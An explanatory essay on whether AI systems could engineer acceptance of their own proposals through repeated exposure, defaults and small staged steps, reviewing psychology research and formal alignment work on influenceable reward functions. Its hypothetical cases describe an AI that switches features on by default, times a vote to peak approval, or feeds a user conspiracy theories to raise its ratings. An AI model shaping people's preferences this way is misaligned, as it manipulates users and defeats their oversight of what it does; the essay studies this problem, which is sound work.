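# Engineered habituation: whether AI systems could manufacture acceptance of the options they propose

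## What would it mean for an AI to manufacture acceptance of its own proposal?

People often come to accept what they first rejected. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* notes, for example, that many people first thought coffee an unacceptable drink and that some countries banned it. People's views change partly because they learn what the new thing does and partly because they get used to it. Engineered habituation means arranging the order, pace and setting in which people encounter an option so that they come to accept it. Governments and advertisers have long done this crudely. The worry about advanced AI is that one system might both propose an option and control how people encounter it, and so produce the approval that seems to justify the proposal.

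### Two histories with the same vote

Take an invented case. An AI system proposes that members of a household record their memories and share them. A device would store what each person sees and hears, and the others could call it up. At first 15% of people approve of the idea. Some years later there is a vote, and 70% approve. (These figures are made up, like the device, and serve only to fix ideas.)

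In history A, volunteers try the device in a public trial with an end date. Evaluators independent of the AI and its makers publish their findings, including the quarrels the device caused. Any volunteer can withdraw freely. After the trial, everyone votes.

In history B, the AI chooses a series of steps. Households first get shared reminders, then recordings of birthdays, then a searchable log of who promised what, and finally recordings of whole days. The AI switches each step on by default, so a household has to act to refuse, and keeps each step too small to provoke an objection. Meanwhile, it forecasts how a vote would go and calls the vote when predicted approval peaks.

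Nobody could tell from the 70% which history had produced it. An AI that followed the rule "do what people approve of" would be equally free to go ahead in both. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make this a general criticism of alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human preferences and values. They argue that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, it cannot distinguish systems that respect human agency from systems that win compliance by shaping what people want. They add that asking people what they prefer is itself an intervention. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, though the odds are identical. So the wording and date of the vote in history B helped produce the 70%.

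Some of the volunteers' new approval in history A surely came from habituation, since they lived with the device for months. The organisers also arranged a setting, but they did so to find something out. A trial that ended with 10% approval would have served that purpose just as well, whereas the arrangement in history B succeeds only if people say yes.

History B is therefore engineered habituation by construction. Its 70% acceptance is also *manufactured consent* only if it exists because someone arranged the process to produce it and it fails the relevant tests of legitimacy. People disagree about what those tests should be.

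### The basic terms

The *mere exposure effect* is the tendency to like a thing more after meeting it repeatedly, without learning anything new about it. The psychologist Robert Zajonc gave the hypothesis its standard form in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), which opens with a news story about a student at Oregon State University who attended a class for two months inside a big black bag. The professor said the other students' attitude changed from hostility to curiosity and finally to friendship. The story is weak evidence for the effect, because the students also had two months to learn that the bag was harmless. Zajonc saw the same difficulty in studies of contact between social groups, where exposure came together with cooperation and reward, so researchers could not tell how much exposure contributed on its own.

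The *default effect* is the tendency to stay with the option that applies if one does nothing. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, measure it as the difference in choices between people who must opt out of something and people who must opt in. They describe three ways it works. People may read the default as advice, treat it as something they already have, or keep it to avoid the effort of changing it. A default that has stood for a while also comes to look like an established practice, which can itself influence people's judgements. *COVID-19 Vaccine Passport and International Traveling* cites an experiment by Crandall and colleagues in which people found torture more justifiable, and more effective, when the researchers presented it as long-standing.

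*Staged familiarization* means introducing an option through a series of small steps, each close to what people already accept. It works because people compare each step with what they accept now, not with where they started. A family that records nothing would find storing whole days an enormous change, but a family that already records birthdays would find a log of promises a modest addition. Someone who would refuse the final option if it were proposed at the start may therefore find no single step objectionable enough to refuse.

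*Acclimatization* means coming to accept something by living with it, whether or not anyone arranged it, so the term does not imply blame. It happens in both histories, as it did with coffee.

*Endorsement* is approval that a person gives on reflection, as distinct from compliance or failure to object. (Jachimowicz and colleagues use the word differently, for a default that people read as advice.) Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that people can endorse or disown their own preferences, as when someone wishes they didn't have a racist instinct. A household in history B that leaves the device running has complied. Its members may also endorse the device, but leaving it running is not evidence that they do.

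Kanwal and Tran propose to measure real endorsement by asking whether a person, judging by their final preferences, would still support the whole path that led to those preferences. This leaves a puzzle even when the endorsement is real, because in history B the path also shaped the preferences by which the person judges it. Kanwal and Tran do not rely on this measure alone; they also want AI influence to stay within bounds that exclude manipulation.

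### What happens when people get used to something

"Getting used to it" covers at least three different changes, and one household can show them all.

The mother learns the consequences of the recordings. Replaying a conversation settles who had promised to collect the children, but she has become a little less frank at dinner. She approves on balance because of how things turned out, and would have voted no if the recordings had caused more quarrels than they settled.

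In the first week, the small light on the device bothered the father, but by the third month he no longer noticed it. His objection lapsed because nothing prompted it any more, not because he had decided in favour of recording. An afternoon spent going through last week's recordings might well revive the objection.

The daughter adjusts her wants. She used to value conversations that her parents could not replay. Now every household on the street has the device, she sees no way out, and she comes to feel that caring about such privacy was childish. Psychologists call this kind of rationalization "sour grapes", after the fox who decided that the grapes he could not reach were not worth eating. *Research on Consumer Purchasing Channel Choice Based on Product Tolerance* pairs it with "sweet lemon", the conviction that what one already has is very satisfying. If a real way out appeared, the daughter's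 old want might or might not return. Adjusting to what truly cannot be changed is often sensible, but the device only seems unavoidable because of how the AI introduced it.

All three vote yes, and their votes are counted together. People in history B learn too, and don't merely go numb. By the time of the vote, they have lived with recording for years, perhaps longer than any volunteer in history A, and they know a good deal about it. But the AI chose which consequences they would meet, and when. It could also influence what they noticed and what they wanted, since small steps give people little to notice and a default in every home makes refusal look futile.

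### How it differs from argument, deception and coercion

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines rational persuasion as influencing people by honest and rational arguments, so that they authentically endorse their new beliefs. People can examine an argument and reject it, and a good argument should be about as strong whenever they hear it. In history B, much of the householder's acceptance comes from the timing and the sequence, and the householder has no premise to dispute.

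Deception produces false beliefs, but everything the AI tells people in history B could be true. The device does record birthdays, and the family knows it does. Coercion removes the option to refuse or penalizes refusal, and every household in history B can switch off every step.

Real cases would mix these. An AI that assured a family that recording would stop at birthdays, when it had already scheduled whole days, would be deceiving them. If schools began to demand recordings, refusal would become costly and the process would become partly coercive. The unmixed case deserves separate attention because neither a rule against lying nor a rule against force would cover it. It may still count as manipulation, which the same report describes as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, but theories differ on what manipulation requires.

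### From the manufacture of consent to preference change

The idea is about a century old. The American journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) wrote of the "manufacture of consent" in *Public Opinion*, a book on how people form views of events they cannot see. He observed that a mass of people can do little more than answer yes or no to a question somebody else has framed. Prudent leaders, he wrote, take their followers into their confidence early enough "to make them feel that they have freely willed the result", and leaders often pretend merely to have uncovered a programme that was already in the public's mind. In an example close to staged familiarization, he described how Britain, America and Germany spread the publication of a big battle's losses over long periods during the First World War, so that no one would form a single impression of the total.

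In *The Engineering of Consent* (1947), Edward Bernays, a founder of the public relations trade, turned the idea into a method. He defined his subject as winning public support for a plan the way an engineer would, using thorough knowledge of the situation and methods proven by science and experience. His engineer of consent studies the public's conscious and subconscious motives, picks themes that appeal to them, and times each tactic "to the moment of maximum effectiveness". The AI in history B does much the same when it picks the date of the vote.

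Bernays called the engineering of consent "the very essence of the democratic process" because it rests on the freedom to persuade, and he insisted that it should supplement education, never replace it. He also held that the leaders through whom the engineer works can take their followers only as far as the followers want to go. This defence assumes that persuaders have rivals and that the public forms its own wishes. An AI that sets the defaults in every home may face no rival campaign, and if it can change what people want, it can also change the limit Bernays relied on.

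Later writers have often treated Lippmann and Bernays as partners. Jansen (2013), in *Semantic Tyranny*, argues that Bernays invented this partnership and portrayed a fierce critic of publicity agents as an apologist for them. She seems right about Bernays's borrowing from Lippmann. But Lippmann's chapter is less one-sided than "critic" suggests, because he also grants that steering masses through symbols may sometimes be the only quick way to get something critical done.

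Researchers on AI alignment came to the subject from methods that assumed human preferences stay fixed while a machine learns and serves them. Franklin and colleagues called for a science of how AI changes preferences, and they distinguished preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They also introduced the term *preference-change preferences* for preferences about how one's own preferences may form. A person might be glad to end up liking shared memory and still object to having come to like it through history B.

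*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the problem mathematically. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that chooses actions step by step for reward, and adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, and each value of θ has its own way of scoring the same events. The paper calls a situation *normatively ambiguous* when no course of action is best according to every θ that the person could reach. Shared memory fits this definition if the person would at first want the device never installed but would later want it always on. The paper also points out that the same mathematics can describe a different case in which the influence seems welcome, and concludes that the formal structure alone may sometimes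 fail to settle which standard is correct. Histories A and B illustrate the same point if one records only the two states of mind and their scores.

In Kanwal and Tran's model, a person's next preferences depend on their present preferences and beliefs, the state of the world, the AI's action *a*, and an interaction structure *m*, which covers how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. Kanwal and Tran leave *m* to designers and institutions. People keep that control in history A, where they set the terms of the trial, but in history B the AI has taken over *m* as well. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, another 2026 paper, describes a possible result, which it calls "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives become its users' preferences through long interaction and the system then appears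 to be serving them.

### Options that nobody has met before

People can compare a familiar option with past experience. If someone has kept Sundays free for thirty years and gives them up after six months with an AI scheduler, their earlier view is well established, and friends can notice the change. Someone unsure about coffee could ask people who already drank it. Shared memory allows no such comparison, because nobody has grown up with it and no other society has tried it.

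People asked about something new have to form a view more or less on the spot. Franklin and colleagues note that when a novel situation brings people's preferences into conflict, they often resolve the conflict inconsistently, depending on the circumstances, the company and how the issue is presented. Kanwal and Tran review research on how choosing changes people's later preferences, and report that this happens most often when the initial preference was weak or uncertain. Both findings suggest that control over presentation matters most when options are novel. They also suggest that the opening 15% was not a firm measure of opinion, since many of the other 85% may have had no considered objection.

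This makes history B easier to carry out and harder to condemn. We can't simply say that the AI overrode what people really wanted, because they may not yet have wanted anything definite on this question. The first reaction doesn't deserve special authority either, since it may reflect *status quo bias*, the preference for the current state of affairs just because it is current. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* describes an experiment by Samuelson and Zeckhauser in which people chose an investment more often when it was labeled the status quo than when it was not. The 15% may partly reflect that bias, just as the 70% in history B partly reflects defaults.

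If neither approval figure can be treated as the true one, we have to examine how approval moved from one to the other. Keeping people at their starting point would not solve the problem either. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of essays on AI and human values, says that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. If an AI quietly prevented any trial of shared memory, approval would stay at 15%, and the AI would be responsible for that figure too.

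## How far do exposure, defaults and small steps change what people approve of?

In both histories, approval of shared memory rises from 15% to 70%. If opinions follow a bell curve and everyone above a fixed point on it votes yes, the average opinion has to move by about 1.6 standard deviations, a standard deviation being the usual spread of people's answers. Psychologists report the effects of exposure and defaults in the same unit, so we can roughly compare those effects with the shift a planner of habituation would have to achieve.

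### Exposure

Zajonc wanted cleaner evidence than the case of the student in the black bag. He showed 72 people twelve nonsense words, which he said were Turkish adjectives, for about two seconds at a time and up to 25 times each, and had them say each word aloud. They then guessed, on a scale from 0 to 6, whether each word meant something bad or good. All twelve words got better ratings from people who had seen them more often. Since a word also gets easier to pronounce with practice, Zajonc repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that nobody could pronounce, and all but one showed the effect. With yearbook photographs of men, nine of the twelve did.

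The ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from five to ten did about as much as going from one to two. That would explain why other researchers found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words, which people have already seen thousands of times. Ratings of a novel option, such as shared memory, have much more room to rise with repeated exposure.

Zajonc suggested that animals and people are wary of anything new, and that the wariness fades if nothing bad follows. Skin conductance, a sign of arousal, fell as he repeated his nonsense words and levelled off after seven or eight showings. On this account, exposure increases liking only while the encounters stay harmless. If an early recording started a family quarrel, further encounters could make the household like the device less.

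*Exposure and Affect* (Bornstein, 1989) pooled two decades of studies and found an average correlation of .26 between exposure and liking, equivalent to about half a standard deviation. When researchers later pooled 268 curves from 81 articles, liking for things people see rose with exposure and then fell, while liking for sounds did not show the same decline. About ten presentations usually produce a reliable effect, but with thirty or more it can reverse for some kinds of material. Some experiments find no effect. One, reported in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, followed the usual procedures with photographs of faces and found substantial evidence against any effect of repetition.

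Whether exposure could engineer acceptance of an option depends more on how people feel about it at first than on the average effect of exposure. Most experiments use things people feel neutral about, whereas a planner would need to win acceptance for an option people reject. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, had people smell the same odours over several sessions. Neutral and mildly pleasant odours became more pleasant, but unpleasant ones did not, although people found them more familiar. It is far from certain that opinions about technology work like opinions about smells. If they do, exposure would win over people who have no settled view of shared memory but do little to change the minds of those who find it repellent.

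It is also doubtful whether exposure works on people who do not notice it. *Exposure Is Not Enough* used the same duration for noticed and unnoticed exposures and found an effect only when people noticed them. Some reviewers have concluded that the effect is stronger without awareness, but the unnoticed exposures in the studies they reviewed were also shorter, and short exposures produce stronger effects anyway.

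Exposure can affect votes, at least when voters know nothing else about the candidates. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Headlines win elections*, asked people to follow stock prices through forty pages of an invented newspaper. The headlines, which were irrelevant to the task, mentioned two politicians, Smith and Jones, one far more often than the other. In a mock election afterwards, 82% voted for the politician mentioned more often when the headlines had been neutral or mildly positive, and 63% did when good and bad news balanced. When the news was plainly bad, 42% did, which is not reliably different from an even split.

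These are large effects for so little effort, but the voters had no party to guide them, no earlier opinion and nothing at stake. Pfister and colleagues expect the result to apply mainly where voters know little about the candidates, as in many local races. They also cite a field experiment in which people followed a real politician on Twitter for a month. The followers grew warmer towards the politician, but the researchers found no effect on how they voted.

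Repeated exposure also changes moral judgment, but only slightly. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, texted 607 Americans invented headlines about corporate misdeeds over fifteen days, including one about a flight attendant who slapped a crying baby. The next day, people rated the misdeeds they had already read about at 79.4 out of 100 for wrongness and new ones at 80.9, a gap of 0.12 standard deviations, which is about half of what earlier laboratory experiments had found. Repetition made people less angry, which statistically accounted for about two thirds of the gap, and each further repetition had a smaller effect. According to the study's fitted curve, even sixteen readings lowered a misdeed's rating by only about two points from its rating at first reading. Someone who thinks it wrong to record guests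 without asking would probably still think so after repeated exposure, but be slightly less angry about it.

### Defaults

Defaults look much stronger. Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons covering 73,675 people and found that making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. In yes-or-no choices, the difference averaged 27 percentage points. But the results varied widely. The default clearly raised uptake in 46 comparisons, made no clear difference in ten, and clearly reduced uptake in two. Defaults worked better for consumer choices and worse for environmental ones. They also worked better when people took the default as advice or felt they already had what it offered. Both effects could operate in History B if households trusted the AI and each new step was switched on from the start.

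But these studies measure what people chose or how much they gave, not what they thought of it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which employees were 50% more likely to join a retirement savings plan when enrolment was automatic. An employee who is enrolled automatically and never cancels may have no opinion of the plan. For the default effect to lead to endorsement, the planner also needs people to come to approve of what they have been doing, and the meta-analysis does not measure whether they do.

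Time to think seems to weaken defaults. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) combined four experiments, one of them with a nationally representative sample, and four pilot studies. Defaults gave an option a clear advantage when people decided quickly and little or none when they took longer. A household has years to reconsider a device in its kitchen, but it may never spend ten minutes doing so.

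Numbers like 0.68 may be inflated by *publication bias*, the tendency for successful experiments to be published and failed ones not to be. The main dispute is over *nudges*, a broad category of changes to how people encounter a choice, which includes defaults. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with statistical models of the missing failures, and the average fell to 0.04. Szászi, Higney and colleagues used a different correction and also got roughly zero.

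Critics replied that the average was the wrong thing to look at. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objected to averaging such different studies. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the corrected models still imply that true effects vary widely from one nudge to another, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5. The models also assume that true effects spread symmetrically around their average. Since 91% of the published effects are positive, that assumption implies that a great many negative results went unpublished. That may be true, but it is also possible that most nudges do almost nothing, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. The published data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

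Replication Index also calculates that the nudges with positive true effects average 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. Averages of this size can occur even if nudges have no effect on average. If effects spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive half will average about 0.4. These averages are useful only to someone who can predict, or find out by testing, which nudges belong in that half. Maier and colleagues had already acknowledged that some nudges might be effective even where the average nudge is not, in a passage quoted in PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging* (2022).

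The dispute probably weakens the case for defaults less than the case for nudges in general, and even some of the sceptics made an exception for defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for missing studies and found that those with *larger* effects seemed to be missing, though they warned that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much.

To avoid the bias caused by unpublished failures, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained every trial run by two of the largest American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. *RCTs to Scale* (2022) covers 126 of these trials, published and unpublished, with 23 million people. Nudges in academic journals had raised uptake by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, which small samples made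 worse. Most of the rest came from differences in the kinds of nudge used. The government trials hardly ever changed a default, so their average is better evidence about redesigned letters and reminders than about defaults.

Recent evidence on climate policy is similar. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) found that the evidence for behavioural interventions without incentives disappeared once they adjusted for publication bias. A planner who relied on the published averages would often get smaller effects than expected.

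### Small steps

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported the classic experiments on small steps in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). They asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Psychologists call this the *foot-in-the-door* effect.

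Another of their experiments found that taking a small step mattered far more than being familiar with the caller. The large request was to let several men spend two hours going through the household's cupboards and listing its products. Among people who had not been called before, 22% agreed. Among those who had received an earlier call in which the caller only introduced himself, 28% agreed, a difference that could easily be chance. The figure was 53% among those who had answered a few questions in the earlier call. The usual explanation is that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, so someone who displays a little sign starts to see herself as the sort of person who supports road safety. If that is right, a family that records birthdays may come to see itself as the sort of family that records things.

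A later review, *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman, Cole and colleagues, 1983), found a small average effect, and nearly half of the studies showed either no effect or a change in the wrong direction. Starting with a larger request can also work. In *Reciprocal Concessions Procedure for Inducing Compliance* (Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues, 1975), 17% of students agreed to take a group of young offenders to the zoo when that was the only request. When the researchers first asked for a two-year commitment and accepted the refusal, half the students then agreed to the zoo trip. So agreement depends on whether the other side appears to have made a concession, and not only on how close a request is to the previous step.

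Foot-in-the-door experiments usually involve two requests, whereas History B has a longer series in which each step shifts the point of comparison. The nearest experimental evidence is Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman's *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009). Participants checked another person's estimates of how much money a jar held, knowing that person stood to gain from estimating high. The estimates rose gradually over several rounds in some groups and jumped all at once in others. Participants accepted more inflated estimates when the rise was gradual, and the experiments suggest that this was partly because they did not notice it.

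The father in the household example similarly stopped seeing the light on the device. Insofar as the checkers failed to notice the cheating, they had not come to think it acceptable. They might well have changed their verdict if someone had shown them the first estimate beside the last. Small steps of this kind make people less likely to object without giving them a reason to approve.

### Changes that people regard as settled

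The daughter in history B came to approve because she saw no way out. Kristin Laurin looked for this reaction outside the laboratory in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), which compares attitudes just before and just after an expected change. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably once it took effect. Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favourably in the days after his inauguration than before it. After Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers played down how much they had previously smoked there.

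These studies are useful because Laurin measured attitudes within days, when people had almost no experience of the bottle ban and the news that it was coming was already old. Learning and repeated exposure can therefore explain little of the change in attitudes. The remaining explanation is the shift from "this will happen" to "this is how things are". The new approval might have faded or grown after those few days.

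### Stockholm and Gothenburg

Stockholm's congestion charge is one of the best documented cases of people getting used to a policy over months and years. In a trial from 3 January to 31 July 2006, the city charged drivers 10 to 20 kronor each time they entered or left the inner city during the day on weekdays. Jonas Eliasson, a transport economist who worked on the scheme, tracks public opinion of it in *The Stockholm congestion charges* (2014). Shortly before the trial, a little over a third of residents who had an opinion supported the charge. By late spring about half did, and in a referendum that September 53% of valid votes in the city were in favour. The charge became permanent in 2007, and by 2011 support had reached about 70%.

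Assuming a bell curve, the rise from 36% to 53% is a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations, and the whole rise to 70% is a shift of about 0.9. The whole rise took five years and is still considerably smaller than the shift that shared memory requires.

The obvious explanation is that people found out the charge worked. Traffic across the toll line fell by about a fifth, queues shrank visibly, and the chaos opponents had predicted never came. When the trial ended in July, much of the traffic returned, so voters could compare the city with and without the charge. The authorities had also put on extra buses before the trial began, which makes it harder to say how much of the improvement the toll caused.

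Another possible explanation is status quo bias. Drivers may have resented the toll as a loss when it was new and later treated it as part of the cost of driving. The timing of the vote is evidence against this being the full explanation. Stockholm voted seven weeks after the charge had stopped, when the status quo was toll-free driving, and the charge still won. However, seven weeks may have been too short for drivers to stop thinking of the charge as normal.

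The debate also changed. Officials presented the toll as an environmental charge, and Eliasson thinks it mattered that people came to judge it as environmental policy instead of as one more tax on motorists. After the referendum, the national government promised to spend the revenue on new roads, which gave some of the toll's opponents a reason to stop fighting it. Someone who moved from no to yes between 2005 and 2011 may therefore have been answering a somewhat different question by the end. In a 2012 talk, Eliasson added that many of those who had changed their minds thought they had liked the charge all along.

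Gothenburg helps to separate these explanations. It introduced a similar charge in January 2013, without a trial or a prior vote, largely to help pay for a package of roads and railways. The city had less congestion to begin with, so drivers had less to gain, but support still rose after the charge began. *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton, 2016) compared surveys from before and after the introduction. It found that changes in beliefs about the charge's effects did not account for the rise, and concluded that status quo bias was the most likely explanation.

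Yet in September 2014, after twenty months of living with the charge, 57% of Gothenburg's voters opposed it in an advisory referendum, even though many people had got used to it. The council kept it anyway. The two cities suggest that familiarity wins some support, but that a majority may require something more, such as visible benefits. Two cities are thin evidence, and they differed in many other ways. Gothenburg's voters were partly judging an unpopular rail tunnel that the charge would help to fund. In Stockholm, suburbs that held their own referendums voted no by about three to two, so the result there also depended on whose votes counted.

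### How large, how lasting, and what happens in combination

If the most generous figures, 0.5 standard deviations for exposure and 0.68 for a default, added up and both applied to approval, support for shared memory would rise from 15% to about 56%. With only the 0.12 that Pillai and colleagues found for moral judgments, it would rise to about 18%. Stockholm's shift by the time of its referendum was between these two in size, and it included the effect of whatever people had learned from the trial.

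Evidence on how long these effects last is patchy. Pillai and colleagues took their ratings a day or more after people had last read a headline, and they cite older experiments in which repetition still affected liking and belief weeks later. A default can last for years if nobody revisits the choice, but that is persistence of behaviour rather than approval. Stockholm is the only case here with approval measured over several years, and by then the toll had become permanent and the politics had changed.

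Pressure can also make people less accepting. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told people about a plan to lower speed limits in cities. Those who heard that the change was certain viewed it more favourably than a comparison group did. Those who heard that it would probably happen, but might still fail, viewed it less favourably. The AI in history B risks provoking the second reaction. Every household can still switch the device off, and the approaching vote reminds people that they can stop it, so they may feel pushed without feeling that the matter is settled.

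Experimenters have mostly studied these effects one at a time, and there are reasons to doubt that their combined effect equals the sum of the separate ones. Some overlap. A default that has stood for a year is also familiar, so counting both would count part of the effect twice. Others interfere with each other. Gradual erosion works partly because people fail to notice it, whereas exposure may need them to notice. Defaults work best when people decide quickly, but a long series of small steps gives a family many chances to ask how the recording started.

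## Why might an AI produce acceptance without being told to?

The planner discussed so far sets out to win approval for shared memory. An AI could behave in much the same way even if nobody gave it that aim. Suppose developers score an AI by how people rate what it does, and its actions can also change how people rate things. The AI can then raise its score either by doing what people already like or by changing what they like, and developers can't tell from the score which it did. Such scoring gives the AI an *influence incentive*. A developer who only wanted satisfied users can create one by accident.

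### When the AI can change its judge

Carroll and colleagues call their model, in which the AI can change a person's cognitive state θ, a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. It has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world, such as whether a device is installed.
- A, the actions open to the AI, usually including doing nothing.
- Θ, the set of cognitive states θ that the person could be in.
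- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ when the AI takes action a in world s with a person in state θ.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in state θ gives to that step.

The ordinary model has only one scoring function, so the best policy is the one with the highest expected total. Here, the same step may score −100 under one θ and +100 under another, so the designer has to decide which score counts. A natural choice is to score each step by the person's state at that moment. The AI then maximises the sum of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over H steps, where θₜ is the person's state at step t and H, the number of steps counted, is the *planning horizon*. Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward*. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for cumulative reward) come close to it when the reward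 is clicks, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

The paper measures an AI's influence on a person against the course the person's θ would have taken if the AI had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that scores best on it makes θ depart from that course. This definition deliberately includes side effects, so it can apply even if the AI has no representation of the person's preferences.

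### A worked example

In the paper's main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob scores being shown them at −100 and being left alone at +10. Seeing them once makes him a believer, who scores further exposure at +100 and being left alone at −100. If the AI stops, he goes back to his original state. These are the totals under real-time reward:

| Steps counted | AI always leaves Bob alone | AI always shows him conspiracy theories |
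|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

Over H steps, leaving Bob alone earns 10H, while influencing him earns −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100(H − 2). Influencing him therefore earns more when H is at least 3. Mixed plans don't help. For example, waiting one step and then influencing him for two earns only 10.

The paper's main text also gives influence as optimal at any horizon longer than two steps, which the arithmetic supports, but the appendix is inconsistent. In one table, the AI starts influencing Bob once the horizon exceeds one step, but the threshold is two steps in a mathematically identical example about a personal trainer. Another table lists influencing Bob as optimal at every horizon.

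Shared memory works the same way, though with less extreme numbers. Suppose a family rates its AI every month and gives it 10 when nothing is recorded. If the AI introduced whole-day recording all at once, the family would rate it −100 in the first month and 20 a month after that, once they were used to the device. From the thirteenth month, the AI's total rating would be higher than if it had recorded nothing. Now suppose it starts with reminders, then adds birthdays, the log of promises and finally whole days, and the family rates it 5, 0, 5 and 10 in those four months and 20 a month afterwards. Its total would then be higher from the seventh month.

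These figures are invented, and they assume the family will come to like the device, which the evidence on exposure and defaults does not guarantee. But they show how staged familiarization could emerge without anyone planning it. Small steps reduce the early loss of approval, so a system that searches for the highest total approval may find them simply because they score well.

A rise in the family's score from 10 a month to 20 would suggest that the change was good for it only if the original and changed families scored on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which a person at first gives 5 for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. After being influenced, the same person gives 25 and 20. Both versions of the person prefer to be left alone, yet real-time reward favours influence at every step except the last, because the altered person gives higher scores for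 everything. Letting the original person lower their first score until influence no longer increased the total reward would not help, because the altered person could raise their own score in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

### Scoring by earlier or later preferences

One remedy, scoring everything by the preferences people had at the start, would make the AI leave Bob alone only if he wasn't already a believer when it learned his preferences. If he was, it would keep feeding him conspiracy theories, and if he somehow recovered, it would try to turn him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking people again from time to time may not solve it, since someone whose preferences the AI has held in place will probably repeat them.

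For shared memory, lock-in could work against recording or in favor of it, depending on when the AI learned the family's preferences. An AI that learned them before the device arrived would have a reason to discourage even a trial, since a trial might lead to recording that the original family would have hated. An AI that learned them five years into history B would have a reason to discourage the daughter from wanting privacy again.

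The paper illustrates both problems with *Overcooked*, a cooking game in which a person and a robot make soup together. Each soup needs three deliveries of onions and one of a plate, and the person comes to enjoy whichever task they do. If the person starts out liking only plates, a robot scored by real-time reward could block the plates until the person turns to onions, because someone who likes onions has three enjoyable deliveries per soup instead of one. A robot scored by the person's initial preferences would instead stop them from ever delivering an onion, in case they came to like it. These cases were worked out in theory and not run as experiments, but the robot in the first case is engineering a very simple form of habituation.

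An AI that serves a person's initial preferences may still change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He hates the life, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

Scoring the whole history by people's final preferences removes even the early penalty for influence, because their earlier objections no longer count. In Bob's case, influence scores higher than inaction after a single step, since the believer he becomes gives that step +100, while the unchanged Bob would have given inaction +10. In history B, a final vote treated as a verdict on the whole process works in much the same way.

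### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI could have when people's preferences change:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | It rewards changing people into ones who give higher scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging the whole history | It ignores every earlier objection, so influence can pay at once |
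| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock preferences in, and can still lead to unwanted change and lasting unhappiness |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | It gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still push them off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter the natural course of their preferences | It often leaves the AI with little to do |
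| Myopic reward | The person now, judging only the next step | It still rewards influence that pays immediately, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designer treats as correct | Someone has to choose that state, and serving it can push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state the person could reach | It often permits nothing except inaction |

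The "UD" in ParetoUD stands for *unambiguous desirability*, which means that under every reachable θ, the AI's policy must score at least as high as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for some θ and worse for none. This works well in one of the paper's examples, where someone cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided person, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying stuck would be worst, so the AI may encourage either career.

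Bob's preferences in his two states don't both favor any action the AI could take, so under ParetoUD the AI would leave him alone. ParetoUD would probably rule out shared memory too, in both history A and history B, because some people who could reject the device would rate even a public trial as worse than doing nothing.

Constrained real-time reward is about as cautious. Each of the other six objectives leads, in at least one of the paper's examples, to influence that its authors consider undesirable. For instance, the natural shifts reward objective protects Bob but drives the poet into his unhappy career. The paper concludes that designers must either accept a lot of inaction or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

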